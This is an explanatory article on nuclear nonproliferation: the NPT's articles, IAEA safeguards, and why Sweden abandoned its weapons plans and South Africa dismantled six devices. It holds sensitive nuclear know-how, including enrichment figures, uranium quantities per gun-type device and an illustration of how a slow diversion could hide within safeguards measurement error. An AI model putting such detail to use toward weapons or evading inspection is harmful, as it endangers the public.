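# Nuclear Nonproliferation and the States That Abandoned Weapons Programs

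## What does a bomb require, and what does the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbid?

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. Its main legal instrument is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their nuclear industries. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

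Forecasters in the early 1960s expected many more states to acquire nuclear weapons than have done so. President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Writing in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who runs a philanthropic programme on nuclear risk, traces the warning to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. The study named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them never built one, and South Africa built several but later dismantled them. Many forecasters had assumed that the barriers were technical, so any state able to build a bomb would do so. Technical barriers do exist, mostly in producing the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb requires.

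### Fissile material

A nuclear explosion comes from a chain reaction in which atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium can sustain this reaction fast enough for a weapon. Both are called fissile materials, and a state cannot mine either one directly.

Mined uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a weapon needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today usually in long chains of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outward. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent. Most of the uranium-238 is removed early in the process. Mined uranium has roughly 14,000 atoms of uranium-238 for every 100 of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment,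 2,400 of the 14,000 remain, at 60 percent 67 remain, and at 90 percent 11 remain. A state with a stock of reactor fuel therefore starts with more than four fifths of the unwanted atoms already removed, and the same kind of centrifuge can remove most of the rest.

Reactors produce plutonium when some of the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, operators dissolve the fuel behind heavy shielding and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. Both enrichment and reprocessing have civilian uses, which is a large part of why nuclear weapons are difficult to control.

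Designing the device also takes skill, but a modest team can do much of the work in ordinary buildings without touching nuclear material. The knowledge did not stay secret for long, according to Robichaud, who names highly enriched uranium and plutonium as the limiting factor. Libya, for example, imported weapon design information and parts for an enrichment plant but never became able to produce a weapon, according to *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr 2019). Making the material takes reactors, enrichment plants or reprocessing plants. These are large, specialised installations that need equipment few firms sell, and they may leave traces in the surrounding soil and dust. States have hidden such plants, though they are far harder to hide than a design team.

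The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects nuclear industries, therefore bases its work on quantities of nuclear material. Its standard measure is the "significant quantity", which the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount with which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded".

| Material | One significant quantity |
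|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) |
| Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium | 8 kg |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), though inspectors have been unable to check the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. That much uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, consistent with IAEA head Rafael Grossi's warning that it could yield as many as ten bombs.

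The figures are planning numbers, though, and people often misread them. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a significant quantity is neither a critical mass nor the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's number. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect plutonium facilities about twice as often, which it cannot afford, so the choice is partly political. Moore concedes that the system arguably has a gap if a state can make a weapon from less than the official quantity.

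The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume that the state has already made and tested the rest of the device, so they don't measure how hard the design is. They show how long an inspector has to notice a theft, which is little more than a week for metal.

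### The stages of a programme

Scholars divide the path to a weapon into stages because asking scientists for a feasibility study is very different from building a bomb.

Exploration means studying whether to build nuclear weapons, or doing research that would keep the option open, without deciding to build them. Australia, one of the early movers in Robichaud's account, explored the option. Pursuit means actively trying to build the weapons, as Libya did when it secretly bought enrichment equipment. Acquisition means having a working weapon, as North Korea did by its first test in 2006. A state can acquire a weapon without testing it publicly, as Israel did when it secretly built a bomb in 1967, and Israel has kept its status ambiguous.

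Latency is the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having done so. A state can have it at any of these stages, or without wanting a bomb at all. Japan, which has experience with both enrichment and reprocessing, is the usual example. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some latency as a hedge.

A nuclear reversal is a government's decision to stop exploring or pursuing nuclear weapons, or to give up finished ones. South Africa gave up finished weapons, ending its programme in 1989 and finishing the dismantling of its devices by September 1991. A security guarantee is an ally's promise to defend a state, sometimes with the ally's own nuclear weapons. In NATO, the best-known case, the United States promises to defend the other members, and during the Cold War it expected allies without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.

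### The bargain in the treaty

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Its original term was 25 years, and on 11 May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, counts 191 parties. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and withdrew in 2003.

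The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five countries meet that definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. An amendment could change the date, but every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty would have to approve it.

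Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the remaining members promise not to receive nuclear weapons, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The treaty does not define "manufacture" or mention latency, and a state can comply while gathering nearly everything a bomb requires.

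Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It also bars exporters from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, unless the material comes under safeguards.

In return, Article IV gives those states an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a promise that members able to help will share equipment and know-how. It does not exclude enrichment or reprocessing. The United States has tried to stop more countries from acquiring plants for either, but according to Kerr those efforts have historically failed because other governments seem willing to accept the plants if the IAEA monitors them well. The weakest part of the bargain is that a state may lawfully take the most dangerous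 step towards a bomb so long as it declares the work and says that its purpose is peaceful.

Article VI commits all parties to the treaty, not only the five with nuclear weapons, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and does not require the negotiations to succeed. States without nuclear weapons have complained about this for decades. The treaty's five-yearly review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

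Article X lets any member leave the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are. The member decides for itself whether the events justify leaving, and the article gives the Council no power to block the withdrawal. North Korea is the only state to have invoked Article X.

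### How safeguards work

Each non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard terms, which date from 1971. They cover all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, starting when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. They do not cover mines and ore mills. A special arrangement may also exempt the fuel of a nuclear submarine, because the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy.

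The state first sends the IAEA a report of all nuclear material covered by its safeguards agreement, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also provides design information on its nuclear facilities. The agency uses these to draw up an inventory, and its inspectors visit to check that the report is accurate.

The agency and the state then divide facilities into "material balance areas", and the operator records everything that enters or leaves each one. Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. The books should show 105 kg. If the operator then measures the plutonium on site and finds 104.6 kg, the 0.4 kg difference is called "material unaccounted for". A gap like this may be measurement error rather than theft, since nobody can measure powders, liquids and scrap exactly. But the errors grow with the amount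 of material a plant handles. If a plant handled 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within half a percent, its margin of error would be 25 kg, about three significant quantities, and an operator could try to hide a slow diversion within that margin.

Inspectors check whether a plant's records match the material it holds. They audit the records, take their own measurements and samples, and fit seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. They also watch for cruder tricks, such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection. The IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors and carries out more than 3,000 inspections in the field. On routine inspections, they have access only to agreed "strategic points" through which material flows. If the agency finds the state's explanations inadequate, it can seek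 a special inspection elsewhere, but it must first consult the state and get its agreement to the wider access.

This kind of bookkeeping can show that a declaration is correct, but it is much worse at showing that the declaration is complete. In 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its safeguarded nuclear activities. The agency later responded with the voluntary Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

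*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes what happens when the IAEA is not satisfied. Inspectors report to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board makes a formal finding of non-compliance, calls on the state to correct it, and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Under the standard agreement, the Board can report a state if the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. This puts much of the burden of proof on the state, since the Board does not need proof of a diversion, let alone a bomb.

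The NPT has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so once the IAEA Board reports a state, any further action depends on the Security Council. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged Council action unlikely because both countries hold vetoes there.

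The five nuclear-weapon states are not required to accept any of these safeguards. Each has volunteered some civilian material or facilities, from which the IAEA chooses what to inspect. India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the treaty, have also put some civilian facilities under safeguards, but inspectors have no access to their weapons work.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People who want to restrain it study the nuclear record because most states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to, which is rare for a powerful technology. Another reason is that AI, like a bomb, may require a scarce ingredient. That ingredient is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI, a leading AI company, wrote that the world would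 probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts".

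## Why did Sweden stop before building a bomb?

Sweden studied nuclear weapons from August 1945 until it signed the NPT in August 1968, but never built one. It belonged to no alliance, so its officers had to plan for a Soviet attack without any promise of help. Sweden also had good engineers, an aircraft industry and its own uranium, though only in low-grade shale.

Much of what historians know about the Swedish plans comes from the defence research archives, which Thomas Jonter studied when writing *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001). The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate paid for the study in order to include it in Sweden's declaration to the IAEA under the Additional Protocol. The inspectorate wanted to show that the weapons work had ended, and some documents were still secret, but Jonter reached conclusions that embarrassed the Swedish state, including that its researchers had exceeded the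 limits set by the government.

### A weapons option inside a civilian programme

Eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Supreme Commander of the Swedish armed forces asked the new National Defence Research Institute (FOA) what it knew about the atomic bomb. That December Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for power and treat the plutonium they produced as a spin-off. The United States had done the reverse, building reactors to make plutonium for bombs and developing civilian nuclear power later. AB Atomenergi, a company the government set up in 1947, was to build the Swedish reactors, and in 1949 it signed an agreement to work closely with FOA.

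This plan shaped the choice of reactor. Natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water, which absorbs too many neutrons. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so a heavy-water reactor could run on Swedish uranium without an enrichment plant or a foreign fuel supplier demanding inspections.

Producing plutonium for weapons and generating electricity required running a reactor differently. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains, and this isotope can set off a bomb's chain reaction too early. FOA wanted plutonium with no more than 2 percent of this isotope, which meant changing the fuel often. In January 1958 AB Atomenergi advised that a reactor built only for weapons would be technically and economically better than one serving both purposes.

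*Sweden has long opposed nuclear weapons* (2024) describes the weapons programme's link with civilian nuclear power as partly a disguise. Jonter puts more weight on the small country's shortage of reactor physicists, whom both programmes needed. When the defence research institute FOA wanted a new weapons study in 1953, it chose Sigvard Eklund, head of research at the civilian nuclear company AB Atomenergi, to lead it. Eklund later ran the IAEA for twenty years.

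Swedish planners estimated the cost and timing of a bomb again and again:

| Year of estimate | Plan | Cost in Swedish kronor | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 5–10 bombs a year | 450 million | First bomb in eight years, probably more |
| 1953 | 1–3 bombs a year | 240 million, plus 26 million a year | First suitable reactor by 1960 |
| 1955 | 3 bombs a year, each with 6 kg of plutonium | 250 million, plus 30 million a year | First bombs in 8–10 years, perhaps two fewer |
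| 1958 | Research leading to a prototype | 120 million | Prototype in 1966 |
| 1962 | 100 tactical weapons | 1,115–1,988 million, depending on the reactor and delivery systems | First bomb in 1972 |
| 1965 | 100 tactical weapons | 1,950 million | Production 5.5 years after a decision |

In every estimate the first bomb was at least five years away, and the clock would start only when politicians decided to build it.

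### How postponement became policy

Only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the plans until 1954, when Supreme Commander Nils Swedlund publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons, mainly to use against an invasion. Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, also favoured them at first. He had studied physics at university and read scientific papers on the subject.

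The Conservatives wanted the bomb, and the Liberals leaned towards it without committing themselves. The Social Democrats were split (Jonter, 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*). Inga Thorsson, head of the party's women's federation, became the leading opponent of the bomb. When the party board met in February 1956, Erlander proposed postponing the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest, but the board agreed to wait until 1958.

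That year FOA drew up two research programmes. The "device programme" would prepare for production and needed 395 people and 120 million kronor. The "protection programme" would study how to defend the country against nuclear attack and needed 283 people and 100 million kronor. In July parliament chose the protection programme. The small difference in cost suggests that the two programmes shared much of their work, since researchers have to learn how a bomb works to plan a defence against it.

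In 1960 the government tried to limit FOA's work by forbidding research aimed at producing technical and economic information for making nuclear weapons. That spring and summer, AB Atomenergi gave FOA detailed reports on making weapons-grade plutonium, including costs and staffing. The government dropped the ban from its instructions starting with the 1962–63 budget year.

In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson alleged that an inner circle had deceived parliament and even part of the government. An official inquiry under Olof Forssberg concluded in 1987 that FOA had always obeyed its instructions. Jonter disagrees with both, finding that FOA exceeded its instructions on a few occasions, but that the defence minister must have known and parliament's defence committee was entitled to see the secret papers. In his view, "protection research" was partly a political label that let preparations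 continue without a vote the government might lose.

Postponement gave both camps something they wanted. Supporters kept their laboratories and could tell themselves they were reducing the time needed to build a bomb. Opponents gained time to organise. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957 but did not have to admit them in public, and the Conservatives could go on favouring the bomb without forcing a vote.

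Opponents of the bomb used the time better than its supporters did. In 1958, 21 writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign. The campaign barred communists from speaking at its events so that nobody could discredit it as a communist front. Labour unions, churches and temperance societies also came out against the bomb. Support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40 percent of Swedes in 1957 to 17 percent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 percent. In 1961, Erlander told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that he now thought nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

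Waiting also weakened Sweden's option to build a bomb, because the bomb depended on civilian reactors, and civilian engineers made decisions about those reactors for their own reasons. By 1965 military planners could see this happening, and they wanted about 50 million kronor for construction work and stocks of raw materials so that production could start quickly if parliament approved it. In the 1966 budget the government rejected FOA's plan for such preparations. It granted half of the 6 million kronor FOA had requested and reserved the money for other research.

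Jonter treats this refusal as the practical end of the plans. The 1968 defence bill then stated that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. The government signed the NPT on 19 August 1968 and ratified it on 9 January 1970. The treaty bound Sweden to a choice the government had in effect made two years earlier. By 1972, FOA had shut down its plutonium experiments.

### How close Sweden came

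Larsson claimed that in 1965 Sweden was six months from its first bomb. Jonter rejects this because Sweden had no reprocessing plant and too little heavy water free of foreign inspection. Sweden had hoped to buy more from Norway, which had already sold heavy water without safeguards to Israel, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009). A single bomb needed about 6 kg of plutonium, but FOA used only about 0.7 kg in all its years of research, most of it on loan from abroad.

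Jonter thinks that by 1965 Sweden could probably have produced its first bomb within two years of a decision. That looks optimistic, because the military estimated five and a half years at the time, and planners in 1961 had expected the reprocessing plant alone to take four. Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010) uses the looser phrase "within a few years", which fits the evidence better. No government ever decided to build a bomb, so Sweden explored the option in great depth but did not pursue it.

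### Why the plans failed

Cost alone does not explain the outcome. In 1962 a study group working for the Supreme Commander calculated that 100 weapons would take about 5 percent of the defence budget over ten years, or 2.7 percent over a longer period. The group favoured the bomb and had reason to make it look affordable, but the military's estimates in 1963 and 1965 were not very different, at 2,200 million and 1,950 million kronor.

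Competition for money within the armed forces mattered more. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear budget to go to the air force, and the air force worried that a bomb would take money from its new fighter aircraft. By 1965 the Supreme Commander was calling the bomb a political matter and asking only for research funds.

The archives more strongly support the explanation based on American reactor fuel. The 1962 group had planned to take plutonium from Marviken, a heavy-water reactor then in preparation. Soon afterwards, a memorandum from a meeting with the chief of the defence staff recorded that Marviken would probably run on enriched uranium from the United States, mainly because it was cheaper. American fuel came with inspections and a ban on military use. Sweden could have switched to its own uranium later, but the officials expected delays and higher costs, and thought they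 could hardly hide the change.

Some Swedes suspected that the low price was deliberate. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, a nuclear chemist at FOA, raised the question with Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied any political motive, asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb, and said that the United States would take an extremely negative view of one. Jonter left the motive open in 2001, but in 2019 he wrote that the United States had cut the price to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Whatever the motive, Ljunggren's plan no longer worked once the civilian programme turned to American fuel, because a Swedish bomb then needed its own reactors.

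There is less evidence that Sweden relied on American protection. A 1960 US National Security Council document stated that the United States should "be prepared to come to the assistance of Sweden" if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, but Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this policy. He infers that Swedish commanders sensed a change in American attitudes and came to believe the US nuclear umbrella covered them. That belief would have made it easier for officers and Conservatives to give up the bomb, though the American document cannot prove that they held that belief.

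The Swedish public was almost evenly divided over the bomb when Erlander first postponed the decision, and turned clearly against it only later. The danger of splitting his party explains that delay better than public opinion does, and he worried about it in his diary. Undén's disarmament proposals at the United Nations later helped turn the public against the bomb, and public opposition made it harder for the government to ask parliament for wider weapons research. Disarmament also gave Sweden another role in world politics. In 1962 it joined the new disarmament committee in Geneva, where Alva Myrdal led Sweden's work and later won a Nobel Peace Prize.

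The timing helps separate these causes. The split among the Social Democrats prevented a decision in the 1950s, when a bomb could still have developed from the civilian programme. American fuel then closed off that route, and by the time the military asked for money to keep the option open, most voters opposed it. Jonter also credits Erlander's skill in managing the dispute and doubts that Sweden would have changed course without it.

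### Sweden under a nuclear umbrella

Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Membership gave it a formal promise of the protection its officers had apparently once assumed. Sweden takes part in the alliance's nuclear planning but does not allow nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime, according to PIR Center's *Nuclear past and present of Scandinavia*. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson has said a war affecting Sweden would be "a completely different situation", Voice7 News reported.

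The subject returned to Swedish politics in early 2026. Breaking Defense's *Sweden weighs Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation* (2026) reports that Kristersson disclosed very early talks with France and Britain about nuclear cooperation in January. In February, Defence Minister Pål Jonson said that Sweden should permit nuclear weapons on its soil in wartime, according to Gotkowska's *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026), but he did not specify whose weapons.

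On 10 January, the daily Dagens Nyheter published an article urging Swedes to discuss a bomb of their own. The article argued that American policy had become unpredictable and that political change could make France and Britain unreliable too, according to the Warsaw institute OSW (2026). CSIS's *Nordic Nukes* describes how a crisis over Greenland, a Danish territory that President Trump wanted for the United States, had shaken Nordic trust in Washington.

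The subject of a Swedish bomb came back as confidence in American protection fell, which gives some support to the idea that this confidence had helped keep Sweden from building one. However, a newspaper article does not amount to a weapons programme, and the government has looked to its allies' weapons while Sweden remains bound by the NPT. Jonter noted in 2001 that Sweden's restraint could never conclusively disprove the theory that capable states eventually build the bomb, because a new threat might change a later government's mind.

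Swedish forces have since begun to practise with nuclear-armed allies. In October 2026 Sweden sent Gripen fighters to NATO's annual nuclear exercise (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026). In November it held its first nuclear-deterrence exercise with France, without actual nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026). But French protection may not end Sweden's dependence on the United States. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that France's wider role in defending Europe can succeed only if NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continue, and those depend mainly on American weapons.

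## Why did South Africa dismantle six finished weapons?

South Africa went further than Sweden, finishing six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1989 with uranium it had enriched itself, and then took them apart in secret. It is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given up all of them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union, as van Wyk and Möser (2019) note in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*.

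### From mining explosives to a deterrent

South Africa produces uranium as a by-product of gold mining. In the 1960s its Atomic Energy Board began looking for a way to enrich the uranium before exporting it, which would raise the price. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) reports that no other country would sell South Africa the technology, so its scientists developed their own process. Prime Minister John Vorster announced the project in July 1970 and said it was peaceful. The pilot plant began full operation in March 1977 and produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978.

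The Board was also studying nuclear explosives for mining, an idea the United States was then pursuing, and in 1971 the minister of mines approved secret research. Officials disagree about when this became a weapons programme. The IAEA's inspectors and F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, dated the change to 1974. Stumpf, who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, puts it at about 1977 (Stumpf 1995). According to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington 1999), officials of Armscor, the state arms company, dated it to October 1978.

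The date matters because South African leaders justified the bomb by pointing to the Cuban troops who began arriving in Angola in 1975 with Soviet support. If the inspectors are right, the decision came before the troops arrived. But a coup in Portugal in 1974 had already doomed the colonial governments of Angola and Mozambique, which South Africa had counted on as a buffer.

South Africa's white minority government denied the black majority political rights under apartheid. It also ruled neighbouring Namibia, where a border war drew its army into Angola. It believed that communists controlled the African National Congress (ANC), the main black liberation movement, and it expected little Western help. In 1976 the US Congress ended American involvement in Angola, and the US government stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor, although the reactor was under IAEA safeguards.

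By 1977 the Board had two test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite spotted the site on 30 July, the Soviet Union alerted the United States a week later, and Vorster abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure. The enrichment plant had not yet made enough material for a bomb, so the test planned for that August would have used depleted uranium and could not have caused a nuclear explosion. The Board had planned a nuclear test for 1978.

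In April 1978 the government approved a strategy with three phases. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States and perhaps other powers about them. If those powers still did not step in, it would announce the weapons publicly or explode one underground. The government wanted to frighten Western governments into helping, and it never went beyond the first phase.

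South African leaders have always said they never intended to use the weapons in battle. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the designs for the IAEA in 1993, finds it convenient that their later accounts leave out any military mission. Senior Armscor managers had ideas for much larger warheads aimed at cities, though he saw no sign that the armed forces had asked for them.

### Six devices and their uranium

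All the finished devices were gun-type weapons, the simplest kind. A charge of propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another. Each piece is too small to sustain a chain reaction, but the two together are large enough. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima worked this way, and the United States had not tested it first. The design suited a government that wanted to keep others unsure whether it had nuclear weapons, because a nuclear test would have revealed them. But it needs far more uranium than an implosion weapon, which compresses its core.

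The first device, which the Board completed in November 1979, held 55 kg of uranium enriched to about 80 percent. That is about 44 kg of uranium-235, or nearly two of the IAEA's significant quantities. Six such devices would need 330 kg of enriched uranium, and the seven the government eventually planned would need 385 kg. NTI, a Washington research group, gives 50 to 60 kg per device, or 350 to 420 kg for seven.

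The enrichment plant made considerably more than that. In *Highly enriched uranium production for South African nuclear weapons*, Cochran (1994) estimated that its total output was equivalent to 735 ± 53 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium.

| | Enriched uranium | Uranium-235 in it |
|---|---|---|
| First device | 55 kg at 80% | 44 kg |
| Six devices like the first | 330 kg at 80% | 264 kg |
| Seven devices like the first | 385 kg at 80% | 308 kg |
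| Cochran's estimate of total output | 735 kg at 90% | about 660 kg |

On these figures, the weapons used about half of the uranium-235. Cochran calculated that the total could have supplied twelve Hiroshima-type bombs, but much of it was not enriched enough. Albright (2015) reports in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* that the plant had operating problems and produced a considerable amount of material enriched to less than 90 percent. Some of the uranium went into fuel for the research reactor, and operators blended some with less enriched uranium to fuel the Koeberg power station near Cape Town.

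Only five of the six devices were weapons that an aircraft could carry. South Africa built the first for an underground demonstration and never converted it. Stumpf writes that the others followed "at an orderly pace" from 1982, but Kelley and the IAEA both contradict this. Kelley writes that a dummy test in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect and that Armscor spent years correcting it, so the armed forces had no usable bomb until June 1988. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) dates the first qualified production model to August 1987 and attributes the delay to rigorous safety engineering. South Africa therefore could not safely have used its nuclear deterrent for most of the war in Angola.

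### The reversal

P. W. Botha, who succeeded Vorster in 1978, first limited the programme in September 1985, when he capped it at seven gun-type devices and stopped work on plutonium weapons. Stumpf sees this as possibly the first sign of the later reversal. But Botha had not decided to give up the arsenal. Armscor obtained money in 1985 to develop implosion weapons, built a new laboratory for them, and planned to replace all seven devices with improved ones by 2000.

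In 1987 the fighting in Angola reached a stalemate. Fearing escalation, South Africa asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union in July 1988 for talks on joining the NPT. By Kelley's dating, Armscor had delivered its first usable bombs one month earlier. On 22 December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba settled the regional war in an agreement that gave Namibia independence and sent the foreign troops home.

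Botha suffered a stroke in January 1989 and resigned in August. De Klerk won the presidency in September and told his senior advisers that month that South Africa would have to dismantle both apartheid and the bomb to end its isolation. A committee of officials drew up a plan, and the cabinet approved it in November. The enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990, and on 26 February de Klerk gave the written order to destroy the weapons.

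De Klerk's officials told him they could remove half of every device first, which would disable the whole arsenal quickly, or dismantle the devices one at a time. He chose the slower way, which kept some deterrent until the end. Work began in July 1990, and Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor, audited it. South Africa joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state on 10 July 1991. The last of the weapons uranium returned to the Atomic Energy Corporation eight weeks later, on the night of 5 September, ten days before the IAEA safeguards agreement took effect.

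Van Wyk and Möser find that de Klerk delayed joining the treaty because he feared right-wing whites would treat accession as a sell-out, and because his government hoped to bargain for a return to full membership in the IAEA's activities. His government also wanted its black-ruled neighbours to join first, so that it could present this as a political victory. According to Möser's *Disarming Apartheid* (2024), as reported in MacKinnon's (2025) review, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to press those neighbours into joining.

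De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until 24 March 1993. Stumpf stresses that the NPT did not require him to, because the treaty covers only what a state does after it joins. But inspectors had already seen South Africa's uranium. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of inspectors' recollections, the leader of the inspection team says that the country had far too much uranium to explain as reactor fuel, and that the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself if de Klerk had not.

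### Four explanations

De Klerk said that the weapons lost their purpose when the regional wars ended and Soviet communism collapsed. The timing fits, since the cabinet's decision came eleven months after the settlement. But a shrinking threat does not explain why Botha capped the arsenal in 1985, when the war was going badly. De Klerk's explanation also assumes that the bomb had been useful against the threat. Liberman (2001) interviewed dozens of South African policymakers for *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* and judged that the threat had always been remote and that nuclear deterrence could do little about it.

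In a 2017 interview with Möser, de Klerk described a narrower effect, saying the changed situation "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of their arguments. He said he had disliked the programme since he first learned of it as a minister and thought the bomb meaningless in a bush war. He had an obvious interest in saying so afterwards, and van Wyk and Möser list him as a member of the cabinet committee that supervised the programme from 1978. Still, his account fits the events of 1989, when the armed forces did not object and Armscor had become more interested in satellites and conventional missiles.

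There is better evidence for the influence of isolation. In September 1988, a year before de Klerk took office, someone in the foreign ministry wrote an unsigned memorandum against the bomb. Van Wyk and Möser think the author was Foreign Minister Pik Botha or his director-general, because they were the only people in the ministry who belonged to the committee. The author argued that years of nuclear ambiguity had not stopped ANC attacks, boycotts or sanctions, and had made the country more isolated. The author also warned that revealing the weapons in a crisis might provoke the superpowers into striking first, and asked whom South Africa could effectively bomb in the region's sparsely populated open country. Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation still wanted to keep the military programme then.

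The memorandum supports Pik Botha's later claim that he had lobbied both presidents to disarm. De Klerk recalled that Botha advised him to repair relations with the world by releasing the ANC leader Nelson Mandela and by dismantling the weapons and joining the NPT.

Giving up the bomb could not have ended South Africa's isolation by itself, because most of the sanctions were a response to apartheid. Stumpf writes that officials had long considered NPT membership worthless without political reform at home. De Klerk released Mandela and legalised the ANC in the same month that he ordered the bombs destroyed, and these reforms gave South Africa more to gain from disarming.

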